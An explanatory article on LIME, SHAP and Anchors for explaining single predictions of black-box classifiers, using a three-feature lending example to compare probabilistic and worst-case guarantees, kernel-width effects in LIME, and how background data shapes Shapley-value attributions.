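# LIME, SHAP and other explanations of single predictions by black-box classifiers, and what they guarantee

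## What does an explanation of one prediction claim, and what would guarantee it?

LIME, SHAP and Anchors are methods for explaining a single output of a machine-learning model, such as why a bank's software approved a particular loan application. They came out between 2016 and 2018 and belong to a field called explainable AI. People mostly apply them to models that nobody can read directly, such as large neural networks or ensembles of hundreds of decision trees. In their general form, all three work without examining the model's internals. They run the model on altered versions of the input and condense the outputs into a few weights or a short rule. That summary amounts to a claim about how the model behaves, which may hold for every input, hold for most inputs, or be wrong.

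A classifier is a function that takes a description of a case and returns one label from a fixed list. The description consists of features, such as a person's income or the presence of a word in an email. The instance is the input whose prediction someone wants to explain. In *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, Darwiche and Hirth (2020) consider only classifiers whose features and output are all yes-or-no. This setting is much simpler than a real credit model, but most of the conceptual problems with explanations already arise in it.

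### A lender with eight possible applicants

Take a lender whose classifier uses three yes-or-no features: whether the applicant's income is high, whether their debt is low, and whether they have a guarantor (someone who promises to repay if the borrower does not). The lender approves if income is high and debt is low, or if there is a guarantor:

$$f = (\text{income} \wedge \text{debt}) \vee \text{guarantor}$$

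The "debt" feature is "yes" when debt is low. The applicant has high income, low debt and no guarantor, and the lender approves. Three binary features allow only eight applicants, so the whole classifier fits in a table.

| Income high | Debt low | Guarantor | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | approve (the instance) |
| yes | yes | yes | approve |
| yes | no | yes | approve |
| yes | no | no | refuse |
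| no | yes | yes | approve |
| no | yes | no | refuse |
| no | no | yes | approve |
| no | no | no | refuse |

Real models rarely come with such a table, either because the owner keeps the model secret or because it has too many possible inputs to list. A black box is a model that one can query for outputs but whose internals one does not use. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) chose this restriction when they introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, because an explainer that needs only outputs works for any classifier, including future ones. However, queries reveal the model's behaviour only at the inputs someone has tried.

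Someone has to choose which inputs to try, usually by drawing altered versions of the instance at random from a neighbourhood distribution, which typically gives higher probability to inputs close to the instance. For binary features, Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) use a family of distributions in which each additional feature that differs from the instance multiplies an input's probability by $e^{-\sigma}$, where the user picks $\sigma$. At $\sigma = 0$ all inputs are equally likely. At $\sigma \approx 2.2$ each additional difference divides an input's probability by nine, which is equivalent to flipping each feature independently with probability one tenth.

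### Weights, scores and rules

Ribeiro and colleagues use "explaining a prediction" to mean presenting text or pictures that give a qualitative understanding of how the parts of an instance relate to the model's output. In their example, a model predicts flu, and the doctor sees a short list of weighted symptoms in which sneezing and headache count towards flu and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

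LIME gets such weights by fitting a local surrogate, a simple and usually linear model, to the black box's outputs on samples around the instance. In a lending example from Koriche and colleagues, a linear explanation splits an applicant's 8% interest rate into −3 percentage points for a low debt-to-income ratio and +11 for a short credit history. A list of the two features alone would not show that one lowers the rate and the other raises it.

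SHAP gives each feature a number for its contribution to the prediction. An explanation of this form is called an attribution. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper on how regulators might handle AI models, gives the example of an insurer telling a customer that driving history had a 40% impact on the premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. Attributions look much like the weights of a surrogate, and people often read them the same way. But a surrogate also makes predictions for the instance's neighbours, which we can compare with the black box's predictions. An attribution only divides up one prediction, so it is less obvious what observation would prove it wrong.

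Anchors produces an if-then rule, such as "if income is high and debt is low, the lender approves". *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes an anchor by its rule and two probabilities. Coverage is the probability that a random input satisfies the rule. Precision is the probability that an input that satisfies the rule gets the same label as the instance being explained. If all eight applicants are equally likely, the rule "if income is high, the lender approves" has a coverage of one half and a precision of three quarters, because the lender approves three of the four high-income applicants. Adding the condition on debt lowers coverage to one quarter and raises precision to 1.

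### Average, probable and certain

It is easiest to see what a guarantee could mean for rules, because a rule implies a definite prediction about other inputs. For weights and scores, one first has to decide what they predict. There are three quite different kinds of guarantee.

An explanation can be *true on average over a distribution*. For example, "Of high-income applicants drawn with all combinations equally likely, the lender approves 75%" is exactly correct, but the percentage depends on both the lender and the distribution. Under the tighter neighbourhood above, where each feature flips with probability 0.1, a refusal requires high debt (probability 0.1) and no guarantor (probability 0.9), so the same rule's precision for the same lender rises to 91%. A reported precision is therefore incomplete without the distribution.

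*True with high probability over the sampling.* Without the table, an explainer has to estimate the 75% from queries. If it draws 1,000 high-income applicants at random, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sample averages, guarantees with a probability above 98% that the share approved in the sample will be within five percentage points of the true share. The 98% is the probability that the estimate is this accurate, not any applicant's chance of approval. More queries push it towards 100%, but the lender still refuses a quarter of high-income applicants.

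A worst-case guarantee holds for every input. An example is "The lender approves every applicant with high income and low debt, with or without a guarantor." This claim doesn't refer to a distribution or a sample, and a single refused applicant with high income and low debt would falsify it. Guarantees about averages or about the chance of drawing an unlucky sample are probabilistic.

Research papers often combine the two probabilistic kinds of guarantee. Koriche and colleagues prove that a moderate number of queries is enough to keep the error of their linear explanations below a stated bound with high probability, and that error is itself an average over the neighbourhood distribution. A reader who sees only "with high probability" can easily mistake it for a claim about nearly all applicants, but it refers to nearly all runs of the algorithm.

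If the domain is finite and every input in it has positive probability, a precision of exactly 1 rules out exceptions, so the average-case guarantee is also a worst-case guarantee. With continuous features such as income in pounds, a precision of 1 still allows exceptions, provided their total probability is zero.

### What it takes to force a prediction

For rules that hold without exception there is an exact definition. Write $v$ for the instance and $S$ for some subset of the features. $S$ is a sufficient set if fixing those features at the instance's values forces the prediction, whatever values the others take:

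$$\text{for every input } x:\quad \text{if } x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in S, \text{ then } f(x) = f(v)$$

The full set of features is always sufficient, but it is useless as an explanation because it just repeats the application form. Adding features to a sufficient set also keeps it sufficient, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) points out. An abductive explanation is therefore defined as a sufficient set from which no feature can be removed without breaking the guarantee. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, brought the idea into machine learning from logic, where abduction means reasoning back from an observation to hypotheses that would entail it. Darwiche and Hirth call such a set a "sufficient reason", and older papers call it a "PI-explanation". Recent papers such as *On Formal Counterfactual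 Explanations* (2026) use "weak abductive explanation" for a sufficient set that may still contain unnecessary features.

The approved applicant has only one abductive explanation, {income, debt}. The lender refuses the applicant with high income, high debt and no guarantor, who differs from the approved applicant only in debt, so every sufficient set must include debt. The lender also refuses the applicant with low income, low debt and no guarantor, who differs from the approved applicant only in income, so every sufficient set must include income. These two features are enough, because the lender approves both applicants in the table with high income and low debt. The set of all three features is also sufficient, but it is not minimal because the guarantor feature can be removed.

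This applicant has only one abductive explanation, {income, debt}. If the same person also had a guarantor, there would be two, {guarantor} and {income, debt}, each of which forces approval alone. Both are minimal, because neither contains a feature that could be removed, even though one is twice as long as the other. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) therefore distinguishes minimal explanations from those of minimum size, which here would be {guarantor}. Darwiche and Hirth conclude that a decision can be said to have been made "because" of certain characteristics only if they form the sole sufficient reason. By this rule, the original applicant got the loan because of high income and low debt, but neither set can be called the reason the applicant with a guarantor got it. An explainer that reports only one of the two sets for that applicant gives a correct but incomplete account.

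Knowing which features are sufficient for a prediction is also not enough to know what would have changed it. *Explainability is Not a Game*, an article in *Communications of the ACM* that argues for the logical approach, answers that question with contrastive explanations, which are minimal sets of features that can flip the prediction when they vary and the rest stay fixed. For the approved applicant these sets are {income} and {debt}, since changing either feature alone can lead to a refusal. Every abductive explanation shares at least one feature with every contrastive one.

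A worst-case guarantee covers "every input" only within a stated domain, and enlarging that domain can break it. Suppose that, because of how the lender collects its data, nobody with a high income ever has high debt. Two rows of the table then describe people who cannot exist, and {income} alone becomes sufficient. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) works through a similar case, in which a company shortlists graduates according to the courses they took. Guaranteeing one of the decisions takes three facts about the student over all combinations of courses, but only two over the combinations that can actually occur.

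Checking an explanation against a table of all possible inputs works for small feature spaces. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) gives an example with 32 possible inputs, few enough to check by hand. Thirty binary features give more than a billion. The method of Ignatiev and colleagues avoids enumerating the inputs by encoding the model as constraints for a logical solver, which requires access to the model's internals.

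### Where the kind of guarantee matters

Developers use these explanations to find faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. A count of words in the training data confirmed the suspicion this raised. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The explanation was useful without any guarantee because the developer could check the suspicion directly, and a false one would have taken only a few minutes to rule out.

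The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms run with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 81% of the firms using AI used some explainability method, and that 64% used SHAP. These figures cover all uses of AI in the firms, so they do not show how many customers receive an explanation. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that developers and regulators care more about how a model behaves overall, whereas an individual customer wants to know what drove one credit decision. Like the customer, the doctor with the flu prediction is concerned with a single case, and has to decide whether to trust the output for one patient.

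A person in that position usually has no second source to check the explanation against, and may act on it. Suppose the lender tells people that it approves applicants with high incomes. Under the uniform distribution, that is true of three in four high-income applicants, but it misleads the rest, who have high debt and no guarantor. Günther and colleagues make a similar distinction. They accept that explanations without firm support may do little harm in exploratory analysis or debugging, but see a problem in safety-critical and legal settings, where recipients expect reliable explanations. *Explainability is Not a Game* goes further and demands the strongest guarantees of rigour whenever a model's decisions affect people.

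A rule without exceptions can be long. Koriche and colleagues imagine a loan approval for which such a rule needs six conditions, among them account age, citizenship and time in employment. A rule with only two conditions, on income and on debt relative to income, is readable but might hold for only 98% of the applicants who match it. They cite psychological work suggesting that people can reason about four or five interacting variables at most, so the six-condition rule may be correct and still explain nothing to its reader.

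## How does LIME fit a simple model around one input?

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits its linear surrogate to thousands of altered copies of the instance, and copies that resemble the instance count for more. The user sees the surrogate's weights, or only the largest few.

### From an input to a list of weights

The features that a black box uses internally are often unsuitable for explanations. For example, a text classifier may turn each word into several hundred numbers, and a weight on one of those numbers would mean nothing to a reader. LIME therefore starts by describing the instance with interpretable features, each of which is 1 if a recognisable part of the instance is present and 0 if it is missing. These parts are words in a text, or patches of similar colour, called superpixels, in a photo. For the instance itself, every feature is 1.

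LIME then creates samples by randomly changing some of the 1s to 0s. It converts each sample back into a normal input, such as the same email with a few words missing, and runs the black box on it to get a score. For a classifier, the score is usually the probability of one class, and LIME explains each class separately.

Each sample gets a weight from a kernel, a function that shrinks as the distance $D$ from the instance grows:

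$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\left(\frac{-D(x,z)^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

The kernel width $\nu$ sets how fast it shrinks. If $\nu$ is large, distant samples count almost as much as close ones, and if it is small, only near-copies of the instance count. LIME then looks for the surrogate $g$ that solves

$$\min_{g \in G} \; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here $f(z)$ is the black box's score for a sample, and $g(z')$ is the surrogate's score for the same sample, written in interpretable features. Squaring the difference penalizes one large error more than several small ones with the same total. $G$ is the family of models allowed as surrogates, which Ribeiro and colleagues restrict to linear ones. $\Omega$ is a penalty for complexity. In their version, it is zero if at most $K$ weights are nonzero and infinite otherwise, so the reader never sees more than $K$ features.

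Finding the best $K$ features exactly is intractable, so LIME picks them approximately with the Lasso, a form of regression that sets weak weights to zero. It then computes their final weights by weighted least squares. The running time depends on the number of samples and the speed of the black box. In 2016, explaining one prediction by a forest of 1,000 decision trees with 5,000 samples took under three seconds on a laptop, and explaining one prediction by Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes.

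Ribeiro and colleagues tested the procedure on models whose workings they knew. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees on book and DVD reviews so that no prediction depended on more than ten words. On average, LIME's explanations recovered over 90% of the words that mattered. This is good evidence that LIME finds the right features when a model depends on only a few. It is weaker evidence about the sizes and signs of the weights, because the test did not score them.

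### Words, patches and bins

*bLIMEy* (Sokol, Hepburn and colleagues, 2019) splits LIME into three modules that a user can swap independently: the interpretable features, the sampler, and the model fitted at the end. Different choices of modules give a large family of methods that includes LIME, whose text, image and tabular versions differ in the first two.

The text version of LIME picks how many distinct words to delete, with every number equally likely, then chooses that many at random and deletes every occurrence of them. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, report a default of 5,000 samples and show that a sample's weight depends only on the share of distinct words deleted. By their formula, at the default width, a text that has lost half its distinct words has about half the weight of the complete text, so the fit is only loosely local.

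For images, LIME creates each sample by replacing superpixels with their own average colour, each with probability one half. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, found about 60 superpixels per photo in their tests. With 60 superpixels, fewer than one sample in a million leaves 50 or more intact, so the surrogate is fitted almost entirely to pictures with about half their content smoothed away. They also point out that a superpixel of nearly uniform colour barely changes when its average replaces it, so its weight can be close to zero even if it is important. LIME cannot capture some behaviour at all, such as that of a model that labels sepia photos "retro" (an example from Ribeiro and colleagues), because the model responds to a tint that no single superpixel contains.

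A row in a table has no parts to delete, so the tabular version of LIME by default divides each numeric feature into four bins, each containing a quarter of the training data. The interpretable feature is 1 if a value falls into the same bin as the instance's value. Its weight therefore compares being inside that range with being anywhere outside it. To create a sample, LIME picks a bin for each feature and then draws a number within that bin from a truncated normal distribution. It has to draw a number because a bin doesn't determine an exact value, whereas a list of remaining words does determine which words a text contains. Sokol and colleagues identify this draw as an avoidable source of variation between runs. They suggest sampling actual values first and assigning bins afterwards, although the sampler then has to stay close to the instance while still finding inputs that the black box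 classifies differently.

Binning also affects how LIME measures distance. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) explains that the tabular version counts the features that fall into a different bin from the instance's. A value just over the edge of the instance's bin therefore counts as changed, even if it is much closer to the instance's value than others inside the bin. Two applicants who share all their bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the black box scores them differently. LIME also samples each feature's bin independently, so it ignores correlations between features and may query the black box about applicants who could never exist.

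### Two surrogates for one lender

The lender from the previous section approves if income is high and debt is low, or if there is a guarantor. Its features are yes-or-no, so they don't need bins. The applicant has high income, low debt and no guarantor, and we code a feature as 1 when it keeps the applicant's value. We can use all eight possible inputs, so there is no sampling noise, and any problem comes from the method itself.

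Suppose first that all eight inputs have equal weight. The features are then uncorrelated, and least squares gives each one the average score when it keeps its value minus the average score when it changes. The lender approves three quarters of high-income applicants and half of the others, so income gets a weight of 1/4. Debt gets the same. Among applicants without a guarantor the lender approves one quarter, and among those with one it approves everybody, so "no guarantor" gets −3/4. With an intercept of 3/4, the surrogate is

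$$g = \tfrac{3}{4} + \tfrac{1}{4}\,\text{income} + \tfrac{1}{4}\,\text{debt} - \tfrac{3}{4}\,\text{no guarantor}$$

The applicant whose score the surrogate is meant to explain has all three features equal to 1. The surrogate predicts 1/2 for this applicant, while the lender's score is 1. This error is larger than the surrogate's error on any of the other seven inputs.

Now suppose each changed feature multiplies an input's weight by 1/3, so that an input with $h$ changes has weight $(1/3)^h$. This has the same effect as drawing samples in which each feature changes with probability 1/4. The surrogate's coefficients become 9/16 for income, 9/16 for debt and −7/16 for no guarantor, with an intercept of 5/32. Income and debt now have larger coefficients than the guarantor in absolute value. The surrogate's prediction for the applicant rises to 27/32, or about 0.84.

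The table adds a still narrower neighbourhood, where each change divides the weight by nine. The fidelity error is the average squared difference between the surrogate and the black box over the neighbourhood distribution. Here, this is an average over the eight inputs in proportion to their weights.

| Weight kept per changed feature | Income | Debt | No guarantor | Prediction for the applicant | Fidelity error | Largest error |
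|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0.50 | 0.063 | 0.50 |
| one third | 0.56 | 0.56 | −0.44 | 0.84 | 0.066 | 0.84 |
| one ninth | 0.81 | 0.81 | −0.19 | 0.97 | 0.020 | 1.46 |

Every row uses the same lender and gives the exact solution to its least-squares problem, but the ranking flips when each change keeps about 41% of the weight. "The lack of a guarantor mattered most" and "income and debt mattered most" could therefore both be correct LIME explanations of this approval. The narrow version is closer to what most people would want to know, because a guarantor would have made no difference to an applicant who would have been approved anyway.

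The last two columns move in opposite directions between the second and third rows. In both rows, the largest error is for the person with low income, high debt and a guarantor. The lender approves this person, but the surrogates predict 0.16 and −0.46. As the neighbourhood narrows, this input gets less weight, so a large error on it barely raises the average error.

A low fidelity error limits how often a surrogate can be badly wrong. Suppose we read a surrogate score above one half as "approve". A wrong reading then requires an error of at least one half, or a squared error of at least one quarter, so the share of wrong readings can be at most four times the fidelity error. For the middle row, that limit is 26% of the neighbourhood. The true figure is 1/64, or about 1.6%, but the fidelity error doesn't show which inputs are misread.

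LIME does not guarantee a good fit even at the instance being explained. Koriche and colleagues compared it with their own linear explanations, which have proved error bounds and must reproduce the black box's score for the instance. LIME systematically failed to reproduce that score. Its fidelity error was sometimes lower than that of their explanations, which they attribute to LIME not having to match the score. The lender example shows the same trade-off. If we force the equal-weight surrogate to give the applicant a score of 1, its fidelity error doubles to 0.125 and its weights become 1/2, 1/2 and −1/2, which are all equal in size.

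### What happens when the black box is already linear

The first theory of LIME came from Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*. They studied a case where the right answer is known in advance: a linear black box, in which each feature $x_j$ has a fixed coefficient $a_j$. They simplified the tabular version a little, with bell-shaped training data, no penalty term, and a kernel that uses the true distance between values. As the number of samples grows, LIME's weight for feature $j$ settles at

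$$\beta_j = \frac{-\theta_j}{\alpha_j(1-\alpha_j)}\; a_j$$

In this formula, $\alpha_j$ is the share of the weighted neighbourhood that falls into the instance's bin, and $\theta_j$ is proportional to the difference between the neighbourhood's density at the upper and lower edges of that bin.

The coefficient $a_j$ is the partial derivative of the black box with respect to feature $j$, which is the rate at which the output changes when only that feature changes. LIME's weights are therefore proportional to the partial derivatives, and a feature that the black box doesn't use gets a weight of zero, up to sampling noise.

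However, the factor in front of $a_j$ differs from feature to feature. Garreau and von Luxburg ran LIME on the function $10x_1 - 10x_2$, with eight other features that do not affect its value. The two active features matter equally, but LIME gave them weights of about 11.4 and −4.1.

The factor can also be zero. The centre of the weighted neighbourhood lies between the instance and the average of the training data, and it moves towards that average as the kernel gets wider. If the centre falls exactly in the middle of the instance's bin, the feature's average value is the same inside and outside the bin, so the surrogate gives the feature a coefficient of zero. In the experiment with ten features, changing the kernel width from 1 to 0.53 removed $x_2$ from the explanation.

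Even with a linear black box and unlimited samples, the surrogate's prediction for the instance generally differs from the true score, because the surrogate predicts an average over the instance's bins and the instance rarely sits at that average. The lender example has no bins, but it still has an error of 1/2 because the lender's rule combines income and debt with an "and", which no sum of separate weights can express.

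In their follow-up paper, Garreau and von Luxburg analysed the software's default settings for any black box with bounded output. With these settings, the kernel width no longer affects the weights for a linear black box, but the number of bins does. For an instance near the middle of evenly spread data, four bins gave weights clearly different from zero. With five bins, all ten weights were close to zero, because the average of the middle bin matches the average of the other four. For non-linear models, the kernel width can even change the sign of a weight, as happened with a model trained on wine data. Mardaoui and Garreau found the same effect with text. The word "came" counted against the prediction at a width of about 0.1 and in favour of it above 0.2 (the default is 0.25).

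When LIME explains a decision tree, it can give a feature a large weight even though the tree's output is constant around the instance. This happens when the output rises in a distant region that shares the instance's bin on that feature. Garreau and von Luxburg expect the effect to be less visible with many features, since such alignments become rarer.

On simple cases, the image version of LIME gives sensible weights, but their size can be hard to interpret. Garreau and Mardaoui analysed a detector that fires only if every pixel of a certain shape is bright. If the shape lies within one superpixel, that superpixel gets a weight of 1 and the rest get 0. If the shape is spread over $p$ superpixels and the kernel is wide, each of them gets about $1/2^{p-1}$. The right superpixels still stand out, but when the shape crosses six of them, each gets only about 0.03, even though the shape is just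 as decisive as before.

They also found that for smooth models LIME gives similar results to integrated gradients, a method that adds up the model's derivatives along a path from a blanked-out image to the real one. For a network with one hidden layer, the overlap between the two methods' top five superpixels was 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the much larger InceptionV3 network it was only 0.35, though still well above chance.

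All of these papers prove that, as the number of samples grows, LIME's weights approach the values given by the papers' formulas with high probability. With enough samples, LIME almost always comes close to the best-fitting surrogate, though that surrogate may still be poor. The sample sizes required by the proofs are impractically large for narrow kernels. For images at the default width, the bound contains a factor of $e^{64}$, or about $6 \times 10^{27}$. In the experiments, 1,000 samples were enough for a close match, so the formulas are much more useful in practice than the bounds.

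### How local should it be?

Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) found in *S-LIME* that a narrower neighbourhood can be harder for LIME to fit, even though most smooth functions look straight from close up. They explained the same random forest prediction with different kernel widths. Increasing the width from 0.75 to 100 reordered the features, and at 0.1 every weight was zero.

This happens because an interpretable feature is either on or off, so even the nearest sample that differs from the instance differs by one whole feature. When the kernel is very narrow, only exact copies of the instance keep significant weight, and they can't be used to estimate the effect of a change. With the lender's full table and no penalty term, the simple model's weights would approach 1, 1 and 0 as the kernel narrows, which correctly describes the effect of each single change. However, LIME's software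 adds a small penalty on large model weights, and when the samples that differ from the instance count for almost nothing, this penalty shrinks the model's weights toward zero.

s-LIME fixes this problem by fading features instead of deleting them. In an image, it blends a superpixel partly into a black background, and the width controls how far the fading goes. All samples then count equally. As the width shrinks, the surrogate's weights approach the derivatives of the black box. Gaudel and colleagues measured fit by $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect surrogate and 0 for one that does no better than a constant. With each method at its best width, s-LIME scored 0.73 against LIME's 0.10 for a ResNet neural network on one set of time series, and 1.00 against 0.42 for a logistic regression on the Compas data.

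The method brought little or no gain for decision trees and random forests. Their predictions are constant almost everywhere, so their derivatives are zero and a very local explanation is correct but useless. The method also needs a black box that accepts intermediate values, which rules out text. It would also rule out the lender's model, because an applicant either has a guarantor or does not.

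There is no settled way to choose the width, and published descriptions disagree on the default for tables. For $d$ features, Garreau and von Luxburg give $\sqrt{0.75d}$, *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) gives $\tfrac{3}{4}\sqrt{d}$, and Gaudel and colleagues give 0.75. With the lender's three features and equally frequent inputs, each change would keep 74% to 80% of the weight under either formula that depends on $d$, and the missing guarantor would rank first.

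Garreau and von Luxburg consider the default kernel width satisfactory and recommend wide kernels, which avoid the region where weights vanish or change sign. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* objects that such a wide kernel is not truly local. *Green LIME* (2025) recommends a narrow kernel when the black box is highly non-linear, but adds that a sensible width is difficult or impossible to specify when the shape of the black box is unknown, which is the usual reason for using LIME. *Regional Explanations* (2026) observes that real applications have no known true local importance to calibrate the width against.

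This disagreement is partly about what the explanation is for. With a wide kernel, LIME estimates a feature's average effect over the whole range of the data, and with a narrow one it estimates what would happen if this input changed slightly. Both are worth knowing, but in the lender example they rank the features in opposite orders. An explanation is therefore incomplete without its kernel width, just as a precision is incomplete without its distribution. Settings vary a lot in practice. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) ran LIME with a width of 0.1 and 200 samples per instance, whereas the software default is 5,000 samples.

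### Better surrogates

By the end of 2024, more than 1,000 articles had LIME's full name in their title, abstract or keywords, according to *Green LIME*, and many of them modify it. *Green LIME* chooses the samples with methods from the statistical design of experiments. The survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) describes dozens of variants. One of them, OptiLIME, chooses the kernel width automatically by trading fidelity against the stability of the explanation between runs.

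Other work replaces LIME's linear model. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* reports that its method, HF-LIME, reduced root-mean-square error by 64.8% on average compared with LIME. HF-LIME had the lowest error at every kernel width tested, so the improvement does not depend on choosing one particular width. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) compares linear surrogates with ordinary decision trees and with its own surrogate, a decision tree in neural-network form. Ordinary trees give abruptly different explanations for neighbouring instances that fall in different branches. Linear surrogates appear more stable over large neighbourhoods, but the paper attributes this to their rigidity rather than a faithful fit. The neural tree is meant to change smoothly between neighbours while still following the black box where it is nonlinear.

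For the lender, a tree would remove the problem. It would check for a guarantor, then high income, then low debt, and it would be right about all eight applicants at any kernel width. However, the user would no longer get a weight for each feature. And for a black box with too many possible inputs to list, a low fidelity error would again be only an average.

Even a better surrogate only describes the black box, which may use features in unexpected ways. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) notes that LIME can give weight to suppressor variables, which carry no information about the outcome themselves but help the model cancel out noise in other features. Such a weight correctly describes the model, but it will mislead a reader who takes it as evidence that the feature itself predicts the outcome.

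Another option is to derive the kernel from requirements on the surrogate's weights, so that the user has no width to choose. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) shows that if LIME's regression is run without the penalty and with one particular kernel, the surrogate's weights are exactly the Shapley values on which SHAP is based. LIME's own kernel does not satisfy the axioms that define those values.

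## How do Shapley values divide a prediction among features?

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a way to divide a team's earnings among its members. SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, applies it to models by treating the features as the team and the prediction as their earnings. LIME's weights need not add up to the score they are supposed to explain, as the lender example showed. SHAP scores always add up to the difference between the prediction and an average prediction, but Shapley's theory does not specify which average to use.

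### Dividing a payoff among players

Suppose we know what every possible subset of the players would earn without the others, and write $v(S)$ for the earnings of subset $S$. If the players join one at a time, we can pay each of them the amount by which their arrival raises the total. These payments use up the whole payoff, but they depend on the order. For example, if two players have the same skill and the team needs it only once, whoever arrives first gets all the credit. Shapley's solution averages the payments over every possible order. Out of a set $N$ of $M$ players, player $i$ receives

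$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$. With three players, it is 1/3 if $S$ is empty, 1/3 if $S$ contains both other players, and 1/6 if $S$ contains only one of them.

No other division meets all of the following conditions, which Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, credit to Shapley:

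- Efficiency: the shares add up to what the full team earns, minus whatever the empty team earns.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every subset get the same share.
- Dummy player: a player who adds nothing to any subset gets nothing.
- Linearity: if we merge two games by adding their payoffs, each player's share is the sum of their shares in the two games.

We can rewrite any game as a list of bonuses, some of which may be negative, with one for each group of players. The team collects a group's bonus only if the whole group is present. Game theorists call these bonuses Harsanyi dividends. Linearity lets us divide each bonus separately and add up each player's shares. Players outside the group are dummies for that bonus and get nothing, symmetry gives the members equal shares, and efficiency makes those shares add up to the bonus. Together, these four conditions allow only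 one way to divide the total.

### Features as players

SHAP comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Others had already used Shapley values to explain models. Lundberg and Lee observed that LIME and five other methods all produce the same kind of explanation, a base value plus one number for each feature that is present. They then argued that only the Shapley values have three properties:

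- Local accuracy: the base value and the scores add up exactly to the prediction.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input gets a score of zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every subset, its score does not fall.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found a mistake in this result. Crediting each player with what it adds when the players join in one fixed order also has all three properties, so the list needs a symmetry condition as well. That mistake is easy to fix, but they also raised a more serious problem with $v$.

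A credit model usually can't run on half an application form, so computing Shapley values requires a rule, called the value function, that assigns an output when only some of the features are known. Lundberg and Lee chose the model's expected output, averaged over the values that the unknown features might take. There are several ways to take that average, and each defines a different game with its own Shapley values. The axioms still rule out every other way of dividing the total in a given game, so Sundararajan and Najmi seem to go too far in concluding that the multiplicity of games makes the uniqueness result meaningless. But the axioms provide no basis for choosing the game, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the value function as often the most consequential modelling choice in methods of this type.

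### The lender's approval, divided

Take the approved applicant with high income, low debt and no guarantor again, and let all eight combinations of features be equally likely, so that the features are independent. The value function is then the share of approvals among the applicants who match what we know:

| What we know about the applicant | Expected output |
|---|---|
| nothing | 5/8 |
| high income | 3/4 |
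| low debt | 3/4 |
| no guarantor | 1/4 |
| high income, low debt | 1 |
| high income, no guarantor | 1/2 |
| low debt, no guarantor | 1/2 |
| all three | 1 |

We could learn the three features in six different orders. Each row below shows how much the expected output changes as we learn each feature in one of those orders.

| Order | Income | Debt | No guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| income, debt, guarantor | 1/8 | 1/4 | 0 |
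| income, guarantor, debt | 1/8 | 1/2 | −1/4 |
| debt, income, guarantor | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
| debt, guarantor, income | 1/2 | 1/8 | −1/4 |
| guarantor, income, debt | 1/4 | 1/2 | −3/8 |
| guarantor, debt, income | 1/2 | 1/4 | −3/8 |
| Average (SHAP score) | 7/24 | 7/24 | −5/24 |

The scores add up to 3/8, the difference between this applicant's output of 1 and the average output of 5/8. All the other rows have the same total, so they also have local accuracy. But a single row treats income and debt differently even though the lender's rule doesn't. Averaging over the orders removes that difference.

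The missing guarantor gets a negative score even though the lender would have approved this applicant with or without one. The score is negative because it compares the applicant with the average of all eight applicants, half of whom have a guarantor and get approved for that reason alone. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, argue that even exact SHAP scores can mislead people about which features matter.

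Aas and colleagues compare SHAP with LIME using a car insurance model that predicts the probability that a driver will crash. The SHAP scores add up to the difference between that probability and the average for everyone with a driving licence. Aas and colleagues describe LIME as explaining the difference from the average for similar drivers.

### Compared with whom?

In practice, software estimates the value function from background data, a set of example inputs that supply values for the unknown features. It keeps the known features at the applicant's values, takes the others from each background example in turn, runs the model on the results and averages the outputs. The choice of examples can matter a lot. Here are the same approval and the same applicant with four backgrounds:

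| Background | Average output | Income | Debt | No guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all eight combinations, equally likely | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.29 | −0.21 |
| the same, but only one in ten has a guarantor | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.36 | −0.04 |
| the three combinations that the lender refuses | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| one person with low income, high debt and a guarantor | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.67 |

All four rows are exact and satisfy Shapley's axioms. With the refused applicants as background, the scores explain why the lender approved this applicant and not those three. None of the three has a guarantor either, so the missing guarantor can't be part of the difference. In the last row, the two people get the same decision, so the scores must sum to zero.

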